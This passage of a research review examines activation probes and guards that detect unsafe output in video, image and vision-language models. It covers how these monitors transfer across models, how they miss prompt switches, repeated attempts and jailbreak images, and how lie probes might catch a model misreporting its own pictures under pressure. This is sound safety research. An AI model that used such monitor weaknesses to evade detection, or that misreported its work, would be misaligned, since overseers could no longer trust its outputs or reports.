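The guard still worked well overall on the rewritten requests, although it removed none of the disturbing imagery that began in the first chunk. Ordinary image classifiers did better on the other two tests, but they used more computing time because they checked about twice as many frames and are much slower per frame than the video model.

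Among the plainly harmless requests in risky settings, 23.8% produced harmful video, compared with 2.7% of everyday requests. A prompt filter can't prevent this because the requests are harmless. These requests are also the clearest case for looking inside the generator, but the guard did only moderately well on them, cutting exposure from 9.68 frames to 4.21. Retraining on half of the requests that never name the harm reduced exposure on the other half from 3.89 frames to about 2.7, so part of the remaining exposure was due to distribution shift.

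The guard reacted too slowly when the request changed midway. Cao and colleagues suggest that the generator's memory of the harmless opening keeps the hidden states looking harmless after the picture has changed. Running the video model on every chunk left only 1.48 harmful frames, so the delay came from the guard failing to call that model. An operator could also run the text filter again on each new prompt, which would catch switches to explicitly harmful requests.

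Persistent users are another problem. When a simulated user could submit each unsafe prompt up to four times, total exposure per prompt was 8.28 frames, up from 2.53 with a single attempt.

#### Longer streams and a second system

Early detection matters more in longer streams because the viewer has more time to see harm. Over 249 frames, exposure was 134.01 without a defence and 8.78 with the guard, which checked 6.7 frames per harmless stream. Allowing it to check about 20 reduced exposure to 3.76.

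The researchers then moved the guard to LongLive, another streaming generator, without retraining it. Exposure fell from 50.99 frames to 2.40, but the guard ran slightly more checks than budgeted. With a new threshold that kept checks within the budget, exposure was 4.23 frames, and with a guard retrained on LongLive it was 3.57. The guard therefore transferred with little loss, but LongLive and Self-Forcing are both built on the same version of Wan2.1, so their hidden states are probably similar. The result does not show that the guard would work on an unrelated generator.

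#### Removing the harm instead of stopping

Cao and colleagues also tried to remove the harm from a stream so that it could continue. When the guard flagged a chunk, they returned to the state before it and regenerated the chunk while pushing the hidden states away from the harmful direction. They computed this direction as a difference in means, as REINS does.

The guard's average score for the new chunks fell from 9.26 to −5.21, and 88% of the interventions ended below the alarm threshold. Yet exposure fell only from 46.25 frames to 40.74. Pushing the activations had lowered the guard's score but left most of the harm in the video. Switching to a safe prompt as well reduced exposure to 36.03 frames.

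REINS may have worked better because its generators take dozens of steps, which gives them more computation to turn the steering into a different scene. Either way, an operator who steers with a probe's direction needs a separate check on the decoded frames.

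## Whether safety signals carry over between models and modalities

Most of the probes described so far work only on the model they were trained on. An operator who runs several generators, or replaces a chatbot every few months, would save a lot of labelling if a signal found in one model also worked in others. Researchers use "transfer" for three different claims, each with different evidence.

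| Claim | What carries over | What the new model still needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe works again | The method | Labelled examples and a newly fitted probe | Strong |
| A trained probe works on another model | The probe's weights | A way to convert its activations, usually fitted without safety labels | Fairly good for rough pictures from image generators, thin for lies |
| A mapped direction changes another model's behaviour | A vector to add | A similar conversion and a suitable strength | Good for text encoders, uneven for chatbots, untested for denoising networks |

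### Repeating the recipe

Cooney and colleagues fitted the same kind of lie probe to 31 language models, Li and colleagues fitted a separate CSTI detector to each of five image generators, and Kundu and colleagues found a new safety direction in each of nine video generators. The method works in many models, but some settings, such as which layer to read, have to be chosen again for each one. For their deception probe, Casademunt and colleagues used layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B, about a quarter of the way through the network, but layer 47 of Qwen3-32B, about three quarters of the way through.

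*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) trained probes for harmful responses in Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4. Each probe had an AUROC of about 0.97 or higher on data like its training data, yet the cosine similarity between any two probes' weights was below 0.02 in absolute value. The paper concludes that each model has a different detection direction.

The cosine between two models' probes can't show whether the models represent harm in a similar way, because the order of the entries in an activation vector is arbitrary. If someone reorders the entries throughout a model and adjusts its weights to match, the model gives exactly the same outputs, but a probe with weights (3, 0, 0, 1) might now need (0, 3, 1, 0). The cosine between those is 0. A cosine near zero means only that researchers can't copy a probe's weights directly from one model to the other. To compare how the models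 represent harm, they first have to work out how one model's activations correspond to the other's.

### One detector for several image generators

Few studies test a trained probe on a second model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for example, reports F1 scores of 83% to 99% for harm probes on Llama 3.1 8B and lists transfer to other models as untested. The guard for streamed video worked on a second generator without retraining, but both generators derive from Wan2.1.

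Yang's FlowGuard avoids the problem of mismatched activations by turning every generator's latents into pictures:

1. For each generator, fit a linear decoder $\hat{x} = Wz + b$ that converts a latent $z$ into a rough 128-by-128 image. This takes as few as 100 pairs of latents and images, and no safety labels.
2. Blur the result, because most of the fine detail in an early image is noise.
3. Score the blurred image with a single image classifier that all the generators share.

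Yang trained the classifier on five generators, starting with nearly finished images and moving to earlier, noisier ones. For four other generators, Yang fitted only the decoder and left the classifier unchanged. The table shows results at step 20 of 50, measured against human labels of the finished images. The false positive rates are calculated from the paper's accuracy, precision and recall.

| Generator | Unsafe images caught | Harmless images flagged | F1 |
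|---|---|---|---|
| The five used in training | 88–94% | 8–21% | 0.86–0.90 |
| Qwen-Image (new) | 87% | 28% | 0.88 |
| Z-Image (new) | 85% | 8% | 0.87 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (new) | 65% | 8% | 0.74 |
| SDXL (new) | 66% | 16% | 0.74 |

The classifier works about as well on Z-Image as on the generators it was trained on. Its F1 score on Qwen-Image is similar, but about 71% of the Qwen-Image test images were unsafe, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. The classifier also flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones.

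On the other two generators it missed a third of the unsafe images. This is surprising, because the training set includes a closely related model for each (Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5). Yang used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, so part of the problem may be that these two generators need a lower one. An AUROC for each generator would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report any.

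FlowGuard's reported lead of more than 30% in F1 over existing detectors is less reliable. The paper reports that Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, caught every unsafe image from Stable Diffusion 3, but that only 2% of the images it flagged were unsafe and its overall accuracy was 51%. These figures are consistent only if about 1% of the images were unsafe, but FlowGuard's own figures for the same generator imply that about half were. The paper may have swapped precision and recall. The competing detectors also were not trained on noisy images, and the comparison leaves out IGD and Wukong, which were designed for such images.

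FlowGuard lets an operator add a generator without collecting new safety labels. Its classifier carries over between generators because it receives a picture of what each one is making, and an ordinary image filter carries over for the same reason. The result is therefore not evidence that the generators represent unsafe content in similar ways internally.

### Mapping features between language models

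Two language models have no shared picture to compare, so researchers usually run the same texts through both and fit a map between their activations. A probe and a steering vector then need maps in opposite directions. Suppose a linear map predicts the old model's activation $x_S$ from the new model's activation $x_T$:

$$x_S \approx M x_T + c$$

Substituting this into the old probe's score gives a probe for the new model:

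$$w \cdot x_S + b \;\approx\; (M^\top w)\cdot x_T + (w \cdot c + b)$$

Transferring a steering vector $v$ to a new model requires a map $W$ from the old model's activations to the new model's, which turns $v$ into $Wv$. If the new model's activations are twice as large, the steering vector has to double, while a probe's weights have to halve to give the same output. Successfully transferring one therefore doesn't guarantee that the other will transfer.

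*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million, and tested them on eight text-classification datasets. It also took vectors that change which language a model responds in and moved them from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The transferred vectors worked about as well as the larger model's own for some languages and did very little for others, with few cases in between. Neither test involved lying or harm.

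To detect lies across models, *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used relative representations, which describe an activation by its similarity to the activations for a fixed set of reference texts. Reordering or rotating a model's activations leaves these similarities unchanged, so the same probe can be applied to several models. A probe trained on one model family detected lies in two others with a mean AUROC of 0.933. When the method of getting the model to lie also changed, the mean fell to 0.821.

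The lower figure is more informative. In the paper's tests across subjects, every lie came from a prompt proposing a fiction game and every honest answer from a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that a probe could succeed there by detecting the template. The models were also small. Still, 0.821 is well above chance, and the test is worth repeating on larger models with lies that no prompt asks for.

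Steering failed in the same study. Adding the deception direction to eight honest runs produced no coherent lies, and subtracting it from eight deceptive runs never produced the truth.

#### Unsafe tool calls in larger models

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, mapped steering directions from small language models to larger ones in the same family. The directions concerned harmful use of software tools, such as filtering out job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. They fitted the map on harmless inputs only, then added the mapped directions to raise the rate of unsafe tool calls or subtracted them to lower it. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

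| Models | Raised by mapped direction | Raised by the large model's own direction | Lowered by mapped direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | 76.0 | 0.9 | Not tested |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 3.6 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 27.5 | 76.8 | 35.2 |

The mapped directions changed behaviour in all three large models, and random directions changed it by at most 1.6 points. But the size of the effect varied too much across the three models to predict it for a fourth. The strengths of the mapped and random directions were also chosen separately, so the comparison between them is rough.

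A stricter control casts doubt on what the Llama direction represents. Bonás and colleagues shuffled the labels for which prompts had led to unsafe calls and computed a direction from them. It raised unsafe calls by 46.5 points, more than the mapped direction did. The shuffled-label direction is still a weighted combination of real activations, so it points along the ways those prompts differ from one another, which a random direction mostly doesn't. Pushing hard along an ordinary source of variation may be enough to disrupt the model's refusals, even if the direction has nothing to do with safety.

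The measured reduction in Llama 70B also depends on the judge, with estimates ranging from 12 to 39 points. Two of the language models used as judges, Claude and Grok, gave different verdicts on 59% of the 952 candidate calls they reviewed.

### From a chatbot to an image generator

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, took a safety direction from a language model and used it to make image and video generators safer. They needed no unsafe examples for the generator itself. Their method has five steps:

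1. Collect 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene with and without an unsafe element. In one pair, a man lying still on a city pavement becomes a bloodied corpse.
2. Run both prompts through the language model and average the last layer's hidden states over the tokens. Subtract the unsafe average from the safe one, and average these differences over all pairs to get the direction $v_s$.
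3. Run 27,000 harmless texts, taken from Wikipedia articles and photo captions, through both the language model and the generator's text encoder. Centre each model's activations on their mean and fit a map $T$ from the language model to the encoder, using 80% of the texts.
4. Map the direction and rescale it:
$$v_t = \beta\,\lVert v_s \rVert\,\frac{T(v_s)}{\lVert T(v_s) \rVert}$$
5. Add $\alpha v_t$ to every token's vector in the text encoder's output, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

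The factor $\beta$ is the median length of the encoder's centred activations on harmless texts, divided by the same median for the language model. If the medians are 20 and 10, $\beta$ is 2, and a direction of length 3 is scaled to length 6. The rescaling matters because a map fitted on harmless texts may shrink or stretch the safety direction by an arbitrary amount. Without it, steering was weaker and less consistent.

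The researchers compared three kinds of map. The SVD map can only rotate or reflect the activations, so it preserves lengths and angles as far as the two models' sizes allow. Ridge regression can also stretch some directions and shrink others:

$$\min_W \;\lVert W H_s - H_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The columns of $H_s$ and $H_t$ are the centred activations for the harmless texts, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. The third map is a small neural network, which can also transform the space nonlinearly.

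#### Results on four image generators

The table shows the share of unsafe images on 4,703 I2P prompts, with Llama 3.1 8B as the source. An image counted as unsafe if either of two image checkers flagged it. The number in brackets is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much images made from harmless captions differ from a reference set, so a lower FID is better.

| Steering | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
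|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% (29.2) | 28.6% (34.5) | 38.4% (31.5) | 30.4% (31.7) |
| Direction found in the target itself | 8.5% (35.3) | 9.6% (43.5) | 16.3% (34.6) | 9.1% (42.1) |
| Mapped, SVD | 3.8% (34.4) | 3.5% (49.1) | 8.7% (43.1) | 0.2% (73.5) |
| Mapped, ridge | 11.0% (35.5) | 12.4% (42.4) | 17.1% (33.9) | 10.5% (42.2) |
| Mapped, neural network | 11.4% (34.4) | 12.4% (41.8) | 18.4% (33.6) | 12.1% (42.7) |
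| Random vector | 28.1% (31.8) | 29.9% (36.6) | 22.2% (42.1) | 17.1% (45.8) |

The SVD map gives the most striking results, including a fall in the unsafe rate from 30.7% to 3.8% on Flux1-Schnell. It lowered the unsafe rate more than the target's own direction did on all four generators, but image quality was slightly better only on Flux1-Schnell and worse on the other three. This may be because a rotation puts much of the direction where the encoder's activations rarely vary, which would give the generator unusual inputs. Image quality fell so much on Z-Image-Turbo that its 0.2% unsafe rate may largely reflect broken images.

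On Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, a random vector cut the unsafe rate by more than 40% but made harmless images considerably worse. On 1,000 attack prompts from MMA-Diffusion, a random vector cut Z-Image-Turbo's unsafe rate from 39.9% to 14.3%. As with the collapsed videos in Kundu and colleagues' tests, the checkers may flag less because the pictures are degraded.

The ridge results are the best evidence that safety directions carry over between models. On all four generators, the mapped direction came within three percentage points of the target's own direction, with almost the same FID. It also beat the random vector on both safety and quality on the two generators where the random vector had a large effect. But Poppi and colleagues give only one random result per generator. Random directions can vary a lot, as the best of Anthropic's 1,000 showed in the sleeper-agent test, so results from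 several random vectors would be more convincing.

A simpler baseline, which needed no language model or map, sometimes achieved part of the effect. It encoded the names of the six unsafe categories with the target's own text encoder and steered with the result. On I2P, this halved the unsafe rate on Flux1-Schnell but had little effect on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo.

#### Video

The video generator, Wan2.2, was tested on 286 prompts, with four frames checked per clip. With Llama and the SVD map, the unsafe rate was about 75% at a steering strength of −3 and about 7% at a strength of 5. A negative strength pushes the generator towards unsafe content, so the drop from 75% to 7% overstates the benefit of steering over the unmodified generator. Checking four frames can also miss a short unsafe passage.

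#### What the mapped direction reaches

Poppi and colleagues conclude that safety representations are shared across generative models, but their experiment only supports a mapping between representations of text, because the steering acts on the text encoder and leaves the denoising network unchanged. The denoising network receives a different description of what to generate, much as if the user had reworded the prompt. Flux uses T5-XXL as its text encoder, and Wan2.2 uses a multilingual relative of it. Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL and Z-Image-Turbo uses Qwen3, both from the same family as one of the source models.

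This makes the result less surprising, though still practically useful. Models trained on large amounts of text plausibly represent the difference between a sleeping man and a corpse in similar ways. Kundu and colleagues fitted each direction separately, so their directions can't show whether the same is true of the part of the generator that forms the picture.

The researchers also add the direction to every prompt, harmless or not, and never use it to decide which prompts are unsafe, so the experiment gives no detection or false positive rates. Even if the direction classified prompts well, it would be a prompt filter with no information about the random seed.

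Researchers could test whether a probe that detects harm in a chatbot's activations also works on an image generator during denoising. They could run the same harmless prompts through both models and fit a map from the image generator's activations to the chatbot's. They could then apply the probe, unchanged, to the mapped activations and check whether it ranks unsafe images above safe ones from the same prompt.

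### Signals shared by text and image inputs

Vision-language models take images as well as text and answer in text. Both kinds of input pass through the same layers, so a single probe can work on both without a mapping between them. *HiddenDetect* (2025) looks for attacks by measuring how far hidden states lie along a direction associated with refusing. It plots this measure for LLaVA 1.6 on attacks that present harmful instructions as pictures of text. The attacks moved towards refusal by about layer 10 and stood out most clearly in layers 22 to 24. The signal was weaker by the final layer, where many attacks scored lower than harmless questions.

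*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a later detector that had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on each of five attacks against LLaVA. An adapted version of an older method ranged from 0.06 to 1.00 on the same attacks.

Attacks are fairly easy to detect, because a strange image or prompt may be enough to identify one. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* that neither detector's reported tests include cases where the danger depends on the combination of the image and the request. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but unsafe if it shows spoiled food.

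Existing benchmarks for such cases have shortcuts. One set pairs each photograph with both a harmless and a harmful request. A probe still had an AUROC of 0.96 when a plain grey image replaced the photograph, so the text alone was enough to distinguish most harmful requests from harmless ones.

Zhang and colleagues built groups of four test cases by pairing each of two images, one of a safe scene and one of a hazardous scene, with each of two requests, one to act and one to describe. Only acting in the hazardous scene is unsafe, so a probe that uses just the image or just the words can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. A linear probe on Qwen3-VL-8B ranked it first in 95.8% of them.

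A probe can identify the unsafe case even if the model hasn't combined the image and the text. When the image and the text were run separately and their activations joined, a probe reached 93.0%. It can do this by adding a score for each. If a hazardous scene and a request to act each add 1, the unsafe case scores 2 and the other three score 1, 1 and 0.

The probes also transferred poorly between datasets. Probes trained on one of two public benchmarks and tested on the other had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.67. Choosing the best threshold barely helped, because the probes no longer reliably ranked hazards above harmless cases.

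#### A shared verdict

The best evidence for one signal comes from Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*. They made pairs of inputs that differ in one word of the request or one small region of the image but have opposite safety labels. For example, one pair combines a picture of a cliff edge with either "Can I stand behind the railing?" or "Can I stand beyond the railing?" They asked three vision-language models whether each combination of image and request was safe.

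From a certain layer onwards, the last token's activations encoded the verdict along a single direction. A direction computed from the image pairs changed the verdicts on the text pairs, and vice versa. Removing the direction around that layer erased most of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts. Removing the direction that separates "Yes" from "No" in the output layer did not have this effect, so the shared direction is more than a preference for one of the two words.

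But a shared verdict is useful to a monitor only if information about the hazard reaches it. The models judged 78 unsafe images to be safe, yet for 61 of them they correctly answered a separate question about the hazard, such as whether the traffic light was red. Tarzjani and colleagues traced the loss of this information to the step between the image tokens and the text tokens after them. A probe on the verdict direction would tend to miss the same hazards as the model, but a probe on the image tokens might still detect them.

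Other studies find much less sharing. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that disabling the neurons behind refusals of harmful text consistently reduced refusals of harmful images, while disabling the visual safety neurons had no systematic effect. The models also largely ignored a harmful image if the accompanying question was harmless. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) reports that the layers of Llama 3.2 Vision that separated malicious from ordinary text did not separate malicious from ordinary images.

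These findings may be compatible. Tarzjani and colleagues asked for a safety verdict, which could lead the model to combine evidence from both sources. In normal use, the model receives only the user's question. Training can also strengthen the connection between modalities. *SafeNexus* (2026) trained neurons that respond to harm in text, images and audio, and the model then resisted more attacks involving video, even though the training had included no such attacks. An operator still shouldn't assume that a probe trained on harmful text will detect a harmful picture.

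### Models that both understand and generate images

Unified multimodal models both answer questions about images and generate them, so they would be the most direct place to test whether a chatbot's safety signal also works during image generation. No published study seems to have trained a probe on one of these tasks and tested it on the other. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) describes safety research on unified models in general as limited.

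Existing work measures behaviour rather than internal activations. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that most were less safe when producing images than when producing text. GPT-5 gave unsafe results for 26.4% of text-to-image requests and 6.2% of text-to-text ones. For Janus-Pro, an open model, the figures were 64.1% and 50.3%. The two kinds of request used different scenarios, which may account for part of the gap. *UniSAFE* also had models judge their own outputs, and most leading models' judgements matched those of outside judges only about 60% of the time.

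A model that refuses harmful requests in text but not in images may still represent the image requests internally as harmful, having learned to refuse only in words. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) tests refusing and drawing separately in Janus-Pro, which writes text and images as tokens in a single sequence and can therefore do either. The paper measures how often the model refuses, then forces it to draw by starting its reply with the marker that opens an image.

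Text and image tokens pass through the same layers in Janus-Pro, so researchers could train a harm probe on the model's written answers and apply the probe's weights to its image tokens. They would need a new threshold, because the probe's typical scores may differ on image tokens. In unified models that draw with a separate diffusion component, they would also need to map the probe into that component's activations.

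## What honesty could mean for an image or video generator

A harm probe has an obvious counterpart in an image generator, because a picture can be harmful just as a text can. There is no obvious counterpart to a lie probe, because lying requires stating something the speaker believes is false, and a picture made to order usually isn't a statement. If a user asks for a purple elephant on the moon, the resulting picture isn't a claim that one exists.

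Researchers who study image and video generators therefore use terms related to honesty differently. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of diffusion models, uses "truthfulness" to mean how well an output matches facts, instructions and reality. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests video generators for safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy and resistance to adversarial prompts, but not for honesty. No published experiment seems to have trained a probe to detect dishonesty in an image or video generator.

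Four situations come close to dishonesty: a picture doesn't match the prompt, a developer tries to remove a concept from a model but the concept remains inside it, a model detects a fault in a picture it generated, or a user passes off a generated picture as a photograph.

### Pictures that depart from the prompt

Generators often leave out or change what the user asked for. In Potter and colleagues' hallucination tests, seven video generators had average accuracies between 36% and 68%. Image generators have particular trouble drawing several objects at once. In *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (Betti, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026), Stable Diffusion 2 drew all the requested objects in only 31% of images when the prompt named four. The random seed matters a lot, because for 80% of such prompts, at least one of 11 seeds gave a complete image.

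Their detector, HEaD+, looks for missing objects partway through generation so that the system can restart with another seed. It extends the method in *Optimizing Resource Consumption in Diffusion Models through Hallucination Early Detection* (2024). For each object in the prompt, a small transformer reads three inputs:

- a preview, made by estimating the clean latent and decoding it into a rough picture
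- the cross-attention map for the object's name, which records where in the picture the generator is using that word
- a vector representing the name itself

Betti and colleagues trained it on about 45,000 images, using an automatic object detector to label which objects appeared. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 2, which takes 50 steps.

| Step | Missing objects flagged | Present objects passed | Time saved in a simulation |
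|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 90% | 38% |
| 10 | 58% | 90% | 30% |
| 16 | 64% | 94% | 30% |
| 25 | 77% | 93% | 14% |

These rates are per object, but a single flag restarts the whole image. With four objects and independent errors, the step-25 detector would restart about a quarter of complete images ($1 - 0.934^4 = 0.24$).

The estimated time savings are probably too high because the published simulation code treats every object in an incomplete image as missing. For a four-object image, this gives the detector four chances to catch a failure, so its simulated detection rate at step 5 is 94%. If only one object is missing, the rates in the table imply a detection rate of about 63%, and the time saving falls from 38% to roughly 9%.

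HEaD+ gets most of its signal from the preview. The step-25 detector flagged 75% of missing objects without the attention maps, and 62% without the preview. So HEaD+ is closer to an image checker that runs before the image is finished than to a probe on hidden states.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) use attention maps without a preview in *Diffusion Probe*. They noticed that when an object fails to appear, attention to its name in the early steps is often scattered across the picture. They trained a small convolutional network on these maps to predict the score that ImageReward, a model of human preferences, would give the finished image. The table shows the network's AUROC for separating good images from bad ones on 5,000 new prompts, with 25 denoising steps.

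| Generator | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

As with unsafe images, choosing between seeds for the same prompt is a better test than AUROC across prompts, and both detectors pass it to some extent. With up to five restarts, HEaD+ raised the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images showing at least four of five requested objects from 12% to 20%. Picking the best of ten seeds with Diffusion Probe raised the average ImageReward score from 0.71 to 0.82 on SDXL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 on FLUX.1-dev. So internal states carry some early information about how a particular image will turn out, though there is little evidence of this kind for detectors of unsafe images.

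None of this is evidence of deception. If an image leaves out a dog that the user asked for, it fails to match the request, but that doesn't show that it contradicts anything the generator believes, and no claim accompanies the image saying that the dog is there. A probe that predicts the omission is most like a language-model probe that predicts an honest mistake.

### Concepts that remain after removal

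Developers try to stop generators from producing nudity, particular people or other concepts. *PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested whether three removal methods delete a concept from a video generator or only keep it out of the output. The methods were a negative prompt, which lists what to avoid; SAFREE, which steers the generator while it runs; and T2VUnlearning, which changes the generator's weights.

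PROBE is a protocol that keeps all the weights frozen and tests whether the generator can still produce the removed concept. Despite its name, it is not a classifier on activations. The table gives the share of output in which a detector found nudity. The first figure in each pair is the rate after removal, and the second is the rate under the recovery test.

| Generator | Before removal | Negative prompt | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning |
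|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56% | 43% → 56% | 35% → 56% | 20% → 29% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 56% | 47% → 62% | 38% → 58% | 11% → 12% |
| Wan2.2-5B | 67% | 56% → 65% | 46% → 52% | 19% → 31% |

The negative prompt and SAFREE don't change the model's weights, so it isn't surprising that the concept survives them. Changing the weights worked better, and on CogVideoX-5B very little of the concept came back. In tests with everyday objects, after T2VUnlearning removed garbage trucks, the classifier never recognised one, even under the recovery test.

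Xie and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress concepts without removing them. Most of the table fits that conclusion, but human raters did not always agree with the detector. For the negative prompt on CogVideoX-5B, the raters' average score fell slightly, from 1.42 to 1.31, while the detector's rate rose. The test also gives the generator some information about the concept, so part of the recovery may come from the test itself. Running the test on a generator that had never learned the concept would show how much.

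They also report that a removed concept can gradually reappear over the course of a clip. The effect looks small for nudity. With the negative prompt on CogVideoX-2B, the detector's average score was 0.26 and varied by only about 0.01 from frame to frame.

A video generator that can still produce nudity but leaves it out is more like a model that refuses a request than like the censored Chinese chatbots. The chatbots also held information that they did not give, but they answered questions falsely. The generator makes no claim about nudity, and its ability to draw something is not a belief. Honesty would become an issue only if the generator were asked whether it could still produce nudity and denied it.

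Researchers could use a probe on the hidden states to test whether they still separate prompts about the removed concept from prompts about similar ones. If the states do, the generator still represents the difference, even if it can no longer draw it.

### Models that judge their own pictures

Unified multimodal models can identify problems in images they have generated. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) tests how reliable these judgments are. A model from the Janus family judged whether 500 generated images were harmful, and the researchers compared its judgments with human ones.

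The model's labels matched people's on 78% to 91% of images, depending on the kind of harm. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.52 and 0.64. Kappa is more informative because harmful images were sometimes rare. For violence, the published figures imply that people labelled only about 11% of the images violent, so labelling every image harmless would have matched their labels 89% of the time. The model matched them 91% of the time, but it also identified 84% of the violent images.

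The paper reports that separate image detectors did worse, but some of its figures for them can't be right. For violence, it reports that the detector had an accuracy of 68%, a recall of 72% and a kappa of 0.47, but no set of images could produce all three.

These verdicts were good enough to use in training. The researchers used them to find harmful pictures without human labels, then edited the model's codebook, the list of visual patterns from which it builds an image. On sexual prompts from I2P, the share of nude images fell from 12% to 4%. For subtler harms such as hate speech and fraud, adding human labels gave better results. In UniSAFE, models' verdicts on their own outputs were much less reliable.

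The study concerns harmful content, but *UniCorn* (2026) describes the same pattern for ordinary errors, where unified models can often point out what is wrong with an image and still fail to draw the scene correctly. Such a verdict comes after looking at the finished picture, so it doesn't show that the model knew the picture was wrong while drawing it. A person can likewise draw a bicycle and notice only afterwards that it looks wrong.

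Evidence also suggests that the two abilities rely on partly separate knowledge. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 646 questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture. On world-knowledge questions, the open model Bagel was right 88% of the time in words and 59% in pictures. Drawing an answer may just be harder, so the researchers also fine-tuned three models on altered facts, such as treating a microwave oven as a rice cooker. Training a model to describe pictures according to the new fact hardly changed what it drew, and training it to draw the new fact had little effect on its descriptions. The fine-tuning test set had only about 20 items, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a wrong picture contradicts what the model would say in words.

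A probe could help show what the model represents while it draws. Researchers could train one on the model's activations as it judges finished pictures for faults, then apply it while the model generates several pictures from the same prompt with different seeds. If the probe gave the faulty pictures higher fault scores than the good ones, the model would be representing the fault as it drew it. A lie requires a contradicting representation of this kind, but the picture still wouldn't be a lie, because a picture alone makes no claim.

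### Realistic pictures of events that never happened

A generated photograph of a flood can deceive thousands of people if someone posts it as news. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as lying. On the mainstream view, lying requires using words, so when a British newspaper, the *Mirror*, printed an edited photograph, it misled its readers without lying to them. An essay from Oxford University Press (2019) discusses this case and argues that printing such a picture can be a lie even in the narrow sense. Ordinary usage seems to support the essay's view, based on an experiment with 623 people reported in *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies* (Viebahn and Wiegmann, 2023).

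The deceiver is the person who presents the picture. Lewerentz and Viebahn (2023) argue in *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion* that someone can assert something false even with an accurate, unedited picture. For example, someone could post a genuine photograph of an old flood as today's news. The falsehood comes from how the person uses the picture, so it can't be found in the picture.

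A generator's activations can't reveal whether the user intends to deceive anyone. If a novelist and a hoaxer send the same prompt with the same seed, the generator computes the same activations for both, so no probe can distinguish them. An operator can only decide that certain pictures are too dangerous to produce for anyone, such as realistic images of a politician being arrested, and train a detector for those. That detector is a probe for harmful content, with the same strengths and weaknesses as other such probes.

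### An experiment that would test for honesty

A model that generates both text and images can lie about its images. Suppose it draws three dogs and then writes, "Here are the four dogs you asked for." This could be a lie if the model represents the picture as containing three dogs, but it is a mistake if the model has miscounted. Checking the sentence against the picture can't distinguish the two, because the sentence is false either way. A probe that could distinguish them would have a much stronger claim to detect dishonesty than HEaD+ or Diffusion Probe.

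*AgentDecept* points out that deception depends on what an agent observed, what it represented and the context in which it spoke. An experiment would have to record all three:

1. Ask a unified model to draw pictures with specific details and report whether each one succeeded. Give it its own picture as input before it reports, so that it has a chance to notice the fault.
2. In some runs, add a reason to misreport, such as a limit on failed attempts, but never ask for a false report.
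3. In separate conversations without that pressure, show the model the same pictures and ask about the details several times. Keep only the cases where its answers are consistent.
4. Label a false report as a lie if it contradicts those answers and as a mistake if it agrees with them.
5. Train a probe on the activations behind the reports, and test it on details and kinds of pressure that were not in its training data. Compare it with a judge that sees the picture and the conversation.

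The last step matters because lie probes often fail on new data. Moustafa and colleagues describe an earlier report of near-perfect detection by a probe that reads a prefilled "No", but in their own tests that probe averaged below chance. The labels would also be open to the usual objection that a false report under pressure doesn't prove the model meant to mislead anyone.

A harder version would look for a lie in the picture itself, which is possible when the picture answers a question. Suppose a user supplies sales figures that fall from 10 to 7, mentions that investors are hoping for growth, and asks for a chart. If the model draws rising bars, the chart is false. To count this as a possible lie, researchers would have to check that the model draws the chart correctly when nobody mentions investors. Otherwise the fault could be poor drawing, which Wang and colleagues' results suggest is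 common. Researchers could then compare faithful and false charts of the same figures, and test whether a probe on the image tokens separates false charts drawn when the user mentions investors from those that are false only because of poor drawing.

Many systems have no such model. Instead, a chatbot writes a prompt for a separate diffusion model and makes all the claims about the picture, so a lie probe should be applied to the chatbot.
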